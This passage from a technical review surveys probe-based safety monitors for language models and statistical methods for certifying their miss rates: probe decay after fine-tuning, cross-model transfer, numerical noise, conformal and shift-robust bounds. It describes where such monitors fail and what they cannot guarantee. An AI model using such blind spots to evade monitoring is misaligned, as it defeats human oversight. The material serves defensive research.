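Fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant information rather than erased it. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. As a simplified example, suppose safe and unsafe states differ along one direction by enough for an AUROC of 0.95, and the noise is equally strong in all directions. If an update turns that direction by 60 degrees, the old probe captures only half of the difference and its AUROC falls to about 0.80. A new probe would again reach 0.95. Collecting more labelled activations from the original model would not help, because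 they would only make the estimate of the old direction more precise.

Duan's repair needs no new labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, fits a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient criterion, which counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. However, the personal-information and harmfulness probes returned almost exactly to their original performance.

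### Moving a probe to a different model

Two separately trained models can have different numbers of activations, and even when the numbers match, the same position can mean different things. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each state by its relation to a shared set of examples, called anchors. They run 300 or 600 anchors through each model. For a new state, they join the activations from all layers into one vector $u$ and compute its angle to the corresponding vector $v$ of each anchor:

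$$s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The result is one number per anchor, whatever the size of the model. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change these angles, so a probe trained on the angles in one model can run on another without new labels.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC margin over chance in each of three areas: trivia questions, safety monitoring and mathematics. In safety monitoring, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. Ordinary probes performed at chance level when moved between two models of identical dimensions.

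Transfer sometimes failed completely. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem correctly had an AUROC of about 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. Estimates for the safety probes on newer models are uncertain because those models gave unsafe answers only 1.0–4.8% of the time on one dataset, so a test set of 200 examples contains about two to ten unsafe ones.

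Performance was worse when the data changed as well as the model. A safety probe had an AUROC of 0.65 when it was transferred to a new model and from curated prompts to real conversations. The new conversations were also further from the nearest anchor, which again suggests that poor coverage was a cause.

### Numerical noise

An unchanged model can produce different activations for the same input, because computers round the results of their calculations and the rounding can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared the classifications made by the same probes on three models under different batch sizes and number formats. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and detected spam.

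Only 0.076% of the probe's verdicts changed when it read the end of the prompt, but this rose to 2.8% by the twentieth token of the model's reply. Most of these changes occurred because the text of the two replies differed. When two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the reply then continues differently. The probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the recorded tokens in the two replies differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched.

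The changes went in both directions about equally often, so the AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. Numerical noise therefore produces almost no shift gap in these tests, but it can change whether a particular conversation triggers an alarm. Khatri expects safety monitors with strict thresholds and harder tasks to be more sensitive to this noise.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

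These studies mostly find that a few dozen to a few hundred examples can train a useful probe for conditions similar to training. The large failures occur when the inputs or the monitored model change. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires diverse training data as well as a suitable architecture, whereas Checkervarty found that training on additional kinds of conversation added little to a probe's ability to recognise high-stakes situations. Both can be right, because which kinds of data count as different depends on the probe. Checkervarty cut all conversations off at 1,024 tokens, so those results provide no evidence about prompts a thousand times as long.

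The two studies of synthetic data also seem to conflict. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw performance decline when generated examples greatly outnumbered real ones, while most of Checkervarty's curves rose or levelled off. The difference is probably due to variety, since Tyagi and Heimersheim's generator imitated at most ten emails, while Checkervarty's generators received descriptions of several kinds of conversation.

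*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a more favourable result than Duan on model updates. Probes trained on the original model still worked after distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another. The type of update matters. In a preliminary check, the same paper found that reinforcement learning had barely changed the activations of the available models. Until someone compares these updates on the same probes, it is safer to retest after every change to the weights.

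Many of the labels come from language models. Checkervarty used them to label the test conversations, although people checked 30–40% of the labels for harmful replies and instruction following. In the safety tests by Bakker and Louizos, another classifier labelled answers as unsafe. If the labelling model is consistently wrong about 5% of conversations, a probe that reproduces its labels perfectly has a measured error of zero but a true error of 5%.

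Checkervarty used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim, and Duan balanced the classes where possible. Balancing does not distort AUROC, but it makes it hard to see how many alarms would be false when unsafe cases are rare. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary traffic, which makes that number easier to estimate. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, that would be about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught.

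Most of the monitored models were also small, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes often needed fewer positive examples on larger models. However, the trend was uneven, and they observed it on spam detection, which is an easy task for a modern language model.

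## What can be guaranteed about a monitor's error in deployment

Suppose a developer wants to state that a monitor misses at most 1% of unsafe states in deployment. The assumptions this requires depend on the data available from deployment. If the developer has labelled states, a simple test is enough. If the states are unlabelled, the developer must also assume something about how their labels relate to those in training. With no deployment data, the developer must assume a limit on how far the distribution shifts between training and deployment.

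### An exact limit from a test set

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, turns a count of misses into a limit on the miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses $k$ of $n$ independent unsafe test states. The upper limit $u$ is the miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

If the true miss rate were higher than $u$, so few misses would occur in less than 5% of tests, so the limit holds with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, the sum reduces to $(1-u)^n$, and

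$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Misses among 300 unsafe states | Observed miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 7.1% for a test without misses, because it makes no use of the low error rate. The textbook error bar based on the normal distribution fails in the other direction. With no misses its width is zero, which would suggest a perfect monitor. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains that the Clopper–Pearson interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly and needs no such approximation. (The paper gives the two-sided version, which also sets a lower limit. Its upper limit for 300 states without a miss is 1.2%.)

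Lower limits need proportionally more states. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 cases without an error. It also warns that cases with a common origin, such as documents by the same author, may not be independent. The formula is also invalid if the results influence when testing stops. For example, suppose a monitor misses 1% of unsafe states and its developer tests 299 of them. The monitor has a 5% chance of passing with no misses. If it misses one, the developer tests another 174 states, because one miss in 473 also gives a limit just below 1%. The extra testing raises the probability of passing to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

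A good monitor can also fail a test that allows no misses. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 unsafe states without a miss. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance of passing in advance for systems that act only on predictions that seem reliable. If the true error rate is 5%, certifying that it is at most 10%, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, takes 179 test cases. Certifying fifty categories of cases at once takes 450 in each. If the true error rate is 9%, it takes 13,407 in each, because the test then has to distinguish 9% from 10%.

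### Choosing a monitor on the test set

The formula assumes that the monitor was fixed before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors on the same 300 unsafe states, and each has a true miss rate of 1%. Each then has about a 5% chance of showing no misses. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one shows none is 63%, and the developer would then wrongly report a miss rate below 1%. The same selection effect makes empirical risk underestimate the true risk after ERM.

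The same problem arises when a developer chooses among prompts for a language model that acts as a monitor. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats each prompt as a separate classifier with its own miss rate, so trying many prompts on one test set means choosing among many classifiers. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen monitor on fresh states. The developer can instead divide the permitted 5% among the 20 candidates, which raises the number of unsafe test states needed for a 1% limit on the miss rate from about 300 to about 600.

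Comparing many thresholds and keeping the one with the best-looking results also invalidates the interval. But the developer can use the test data to set the threshold without this problem if the rule for doing so is fixed in advance. Suppose the rule sets the threshold at the lowest score among the 300 unsafe test states. The monitor then misses none of them by construction, but the 1% limit is still valid. The true miss rate exceeds $u$ only if none of the 300 states is among the lowest-scoring share $u$ of all unsafe states, which has probability $(1-u)^{300}$, as before. Priye and colleagues use a more general procedure, which tests thresholds in a predetermined order and stops at the first failure.

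### Labelling states from deployment

If the test states are a random sample from deployment, the limit applies to deployment even if the training states were very different, at least until conditions change. But finding enough unsafe states is difficult when they are rare. If one state in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 300 unsafe states by random sampling requires labelling about 3 million states.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem for failures of language models. A sample of 2,000 outputs per model typically contains no failures, which by the rule of three rules out only failure rates above 0.15%. Measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning precisely enough to compare them would take a few hundred thousand outputs.

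Labelling the states that raised an alarm takes much less work, but it shows only how many alarms are real. The misses are among the states that raised no alarm, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that estimating their number means searching through everything a moderation system left online. About 100 in a million deployment states are unsafe, so a miss rate of 1% means one missed state per million. Ruling out a higher rate requires labelling about 3 million states that raised no alarm and finding none of them unsafe. Knowing which states raised alarms therefore hardly reduces the labelling needed.

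At such low rates, the labels must also be extremely accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that a labeller's false positives matter far more than its false negatives when violations are rare. Suppose a language model correctly labels 90% of unsafe states but also labels 0.1% of safe states as unsafe. If one state in 10,000 is unsafe, the measured share is about 11 in 10,000. This can be corrected using the labeller's error rates, but only if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. If that rate could be anywhere between 0.08% and 0.12%, the corrected share ranges from below zero to about three times the true value.

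### Sampling by the monitor's score

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed by dividing the states into groups, for example by the monitor's score, and sampling each group separately. Suppose that, of a million states, 10,000 raise alarms, 10,000 have middling scores and 980,000 have low scores. If most misses have middling scores, 1,000 labels from that group reveal much more about the misses than 1,000 labels from a random sample of all the states.

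Sampling can miss many unsafe states in the low-scoring group. If 1,000 labelled states from this group are all safe, up to 0.3% of the group, or about 2,900 states, could still be unsafe. That is 29 times the number expected in the entire million. A single unsafe state among the 1,000 would count as 980, since each label represents that many states. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a way to build image classifiers quickly, mentions these extreme weights as a drawback and omits them. The resulting test set has a useful mix of easy and hard cases, but error rates measured on it do not estimate deployment error.

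Importance sampling instead selects a state with higher probability where the monitor seems likely to err, and weights each label by the inverse of that probability. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines importance sampling with stratification. The table shows how many times as many labels a plain random sample would need to estimate the classifier's error rate equally well.

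| Data and share of errors | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the classifier's scores predicted its errors poorly. On another digit dataset with 80 labels, importance sampling alone was better than the combination, with an efficiency of 3.44 compared with 2.20.

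These gains concern errors that occur in at least 0.44% of cases, whereas the monitor above would make one miss per million states. The estimates are correct on average only if every possible error has some chance of being selected. A monitor that is confidently wrong about an unsafe state gives it a low score, and both methods sample low-scoring states least often. A second monitor that uses different inputs could help choose states for labelling, but it may have systematic errors of its own.

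### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled states to attach a guarantee to a monitor's individual outputs. Cairoli and colleagues applied it to their monitors for physical systems. For a 95% guarantee, the procedure is:

1. Set aside some labelled states, called the calibration set, that play no part in training.
2. For each of them, measure how badly the true label fits the monitor's output. If the monitor gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the misfit is 0.1.
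3. For a new state, compute the misfit of the label "safe" and of the label "unsafe".
4. Rank each of these two misfits together with those of the calibration states, and discard a label if its misfit is among the largest 5%.
5. Output the remaining labels, which may be one, both or neither.

The output has at least a 95% chance of containing the true label. The proof assumes that the calibration states and the new state are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. With 99 calibration states, the misfit of the new state's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. The guarantee holds however bad the monitor is, but a bad monitor will often output both labels.

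In most of Cairoli and colleagues' tests with independent sequences, the output contained the true label between 94.8% and 96.6% of the time. The guarantee does not apply to overlapping windows from the same run, because they are not exchangeable, but the team reports that coverage stayed close to 95% for them too.

The 95% is an average over safe and unsafe states, so it hardly limits the miss rate when unsafe states are rare. To control the miss rate, the developer has to calibrate on unsafe states alone. If the threshold is the third-lowest score among 300 unsafe states, a new unsafe state scores below it with probability 3/301, or 1.0%. This is an average over possible calibration sets, and the threshold from any one set can have a higher miss rate. With two misses among the 300 states, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its miss rate is 2.1% at 95% confidence.

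Neither calculation limits false alarms. If the scores of safe and unsafe states overlap almost completely, a threshold that catches 99% of unsafe states also flags nearly all safe ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested thresholds with risk guarantees on two collections of harmful conversations and concluded that the signal a monitor uses limits how well it can perform.

When the calibration states come from training and the new ones from deployment, exchangeability fails. Priye and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and others for a version that handles covariate shift by weighting. Each calibration state counts in proportion to its density ratio $w(x_i)$, and the new state $x$ counts as $w(x)$. A label stays in the output if

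$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, a_i \ge a} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)} > 0.05,$$

where $a$ is the misfit of that label for the new state and the $a_i$ are the misfits of the calibration states. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary procedure.

Weighting can leave most of the calibration data unused. In the full-coverage example, all unsafe deployment states lie between 0.8 and 0.82, where they are ten times as dense as in training. Of 300 unsafe calibration states, only about 30 lie in that strip, and the others have a weight of zero. Without flagging everything, the lowest miss probability that this sample can guarantee is therefore 1/31, or 3.2%, compared with 1/301 without the shift. For a state that never occurs in training, the weight is infinite and both labels stay in the output, which is correct because there is no evidence to exclude either. The exact guarantee holds only if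 the density ratio is known. The method also assumes that each state is as dangerous as before, so it does not cover corrosion in the boiler.

### Certifying low error or rejecting the data

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a way to use unlabelled deployment states without estimating density ratios. The learner receives labelled training states and unlabelled deployment states. It then either returns a rule or rejects the deployment data, and with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ it must meet two conditions:

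- If it returns a rule, the rule's deployment risk is at most $\varepsilon$.
- If training and deployment states have the same distribution, it returns a rule.

The second condition prevents the learner from always rejecting. In the basic version, one rule in the class correctly labels all states in both training and deployment. The deployment distribution can otherwise be anything.

Such a learner is easy to construct for thresholds. The true threshold must lie between the highest safe state and the lowest unsafe state in the training sample. Two thresholds in that interval can disagree only on states within it, so the learner computes the share of deployment states that fall there. If the share is safely below $\varepsilon$, the learner can return any threshold in the interval. Otherwise, it rejects.

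In the full-coverage example with 999 training states, the interval is about 0.002 wide and contains about 2.6% of deployment states, so the learner can certify an error of 5% but not 1%. With 9,999 training states, the share falls to 0.26% and the learner can certify an error of 1%. The Ben-David bound stays above 48% for both sample sizes. If training never visits pressures between 0.75 and 0.85, the interval contains at least half of all deployment states and the learner rejects.

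For richer classes, checking every rule that fits the sample would take far too long. Earlier work found efficient methods for linear rules and some combinations of them, under assumptions about the training distribution. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient methods for neural networks that predict a number. They compare training and deployment through features $\phi(x)$ computed from each state. If two functions are weighted sums of these features and their weights differ by $v$, their mean squared disagreement is

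$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\phi(x))^2\big] = v^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big]\, v.$$

The matrix in the middle does not involve labels. If it is nearly the same in training and deployment, functions that almost agree in training also almost agree in deployment.

The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (a smooth type of neuron), provided that the training states are bounded and meet another technical condition. It grows quickly with depth. For a network with three hidden layers and ten units in the first, as in the monitors of Phan and colleagues, the proven running time with general activation functions is roughly $2^{2{,}500}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sigmoid units allow much faster methods, but nobody can yet certify a large language model's deployment error in this way.

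Rejecting all deployment data is excessive if only some states are unfamiliar. In PQ learning, an older model, the learner returns a rule and a selector that can abstain on individual states. The selector may abstain on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training states, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment states may be both accepted and misclassified. With the blind spot between 0.75 and 0.85, such a monitor would abstain on pressures in that range and classify the rest.

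Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any efficient method for the all-or-nothing model yields an efficient method for PQ learning when the training distribution is arbitrary. If the learner rejects, it must have found some difference between training and deployment states. Their construction uses that difference to split the states into regions, then repeats the process in each region. It ends with regions where the learner returns a rule, regions with almost only training states, and regions with almost only deployment states. The selector abstains in the regions with almost only deployment states.

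PQ learning of linear rules is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, and the equivalence extends this result to the all-or-nothing model. Efficient certification therefore probably requires assumptions about the training distribution, even for linear rules. However, Klivans and colleagues found an efficient method for linear rules when the learner can request labels for states of its choice. This is realistic for physical systems with an oracle, but less so for conversations that people have to label.

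When no rule is perfect, the usual guarantee is weaker. The deployment risk is then at most $\lambda + \mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$, where $\lambda$ is again the lowest sum of training and deployment errors for a single rule, and opt is the lowest training error. Like the Ben-David bound, this allows a risk of 30% when there is no shift and the best rule errs on 10% of states. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the extra term by asking for something different from the learned rule $h$. For every rule $f$ in the class, $h$ and $f$ must satisfy

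$$Q(h \ne f) \le R_P(f) + \varepsilon.$$

Checking this requires only training labels and unlabelled deployment states. For the rule $f$ that attains $\lambda$, it implies that $h$ disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $R_P(f) + \varepsilon$ of deployment states. Since $f$ errs on a fraction $R_Q(f)$ of them, the deployment risk of $h$ is at most $\lambda + \varepsilon$, or about 20% in the example. This bound depends on the unknown $\lambda$, so the learner would still accept after corrosion had moved the boundary.

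### Guarantees before any deployment data exist

Before release, the developer may have only a test set from the training distribution $P$. Suppose the monitor caught all 300 unsafe test states, so that, with 95% confidence, its miss rate under $P$ is at most 1%. If some kinds of unsafe state could be up to 25 times as common among unsafe states in deployment as under $P$, the density-ratio bound guarantees only that the deployment miss rate is at most 25%. Guaranteeing 1% in deployment would require a limit of 0.04% under $P$, which takes about 7,500 unsafe test states without a miss. The factor of 25 is an assumption, and a single kind of unsafe state that occurs in deployment but never under $P$ would make it infinite.

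Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Wasserstein bound with an assumed limit on the distance between $P$ and $Q$. They propose computing the bound's constant $L$ from the network's weights with neural network verification tools. $L$ limits how fast the loss can change between states, and the computed value can be very loose. If each of four layers can triple the distance between two inputs, and the loss changes no faster than the network's output, then $L = 81$, and a shift of 0.005 adds 41 percentage points to the bound. The bound also requires a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to the miss rate.

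### Checking the assumptions after release

Conditions can change after release, so the developer needs tests that run continuously. Computing a new Clopper–Pearson limit every day would eventually cause a false alarm, for the same reason that extending a test until it passes is misleading. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a test that controls false alarms over time and needs fewer human labels because it also uses labels from a language model. In a question-answering experiment, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. More accurate labelling models gave tighter bounds on the risk.

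For some physical systems, engineers can test a safety claim without new labels with a barrier certificate. This is a function $B$ that is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 outside the safe region. If the expected value of $B$ never increases from one step to the next, a run that starts at $x_0$ leaves the safe region with probability at most $B(x_0)$. Engineers can train a neural network to serve as $B$, but this condition on its expected value may then fail in some states or stop holding when the system changes.

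Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test the condition during each run by betting against it:

1. Start with a stake of $M_0 = 1$.
2. Before each step, choose a bet $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/B(x_t)$, using only what has happened so far.
3. After the step, multiply the stake by $1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]$.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 5\%$.

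If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make the stake $B$ grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $B$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however long the run lasts. The sequential tests that Phan and colleagues used before deployment also accumulate evidence by multiplication.

Always placing the largest bet makes the stake equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. If $B$ starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when $B$ reaches 0.4. If $B$ starts at 0.1, it would have to reach 2, and the system may leave the safe region long before that. Cao and colleagues therefore bet only when $B$ has recently been rising. In simulations with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the highest false-alarm rate for any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%.

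They also tested the method on a robot arm, in 180 runs with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. Stopping the arm when an alarm was raised reduced this to 19. This result used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. Some faults pushed it out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated to raise an alarm.

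The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. Over 1,000 runs with a valid certificate, a 5% limit allows 50 false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all those runs below 5% would raise the threshold from 20 to 20,000 and delay real alarms.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate is invalid, not that the system will become unsafe. In one simulation, a disturbance invalidated the certificate and caused alarms in 47% of runs, although the system never left the safe region. Conversely, a valid certificate with $B(x_0) = 0.1$ allows up to 10% of runs to become unsafe, and these runs need not trigger an alarm. A lack of alarms does not prove that the certificate is valid, since its condition may fail in states that no observed run has reached.
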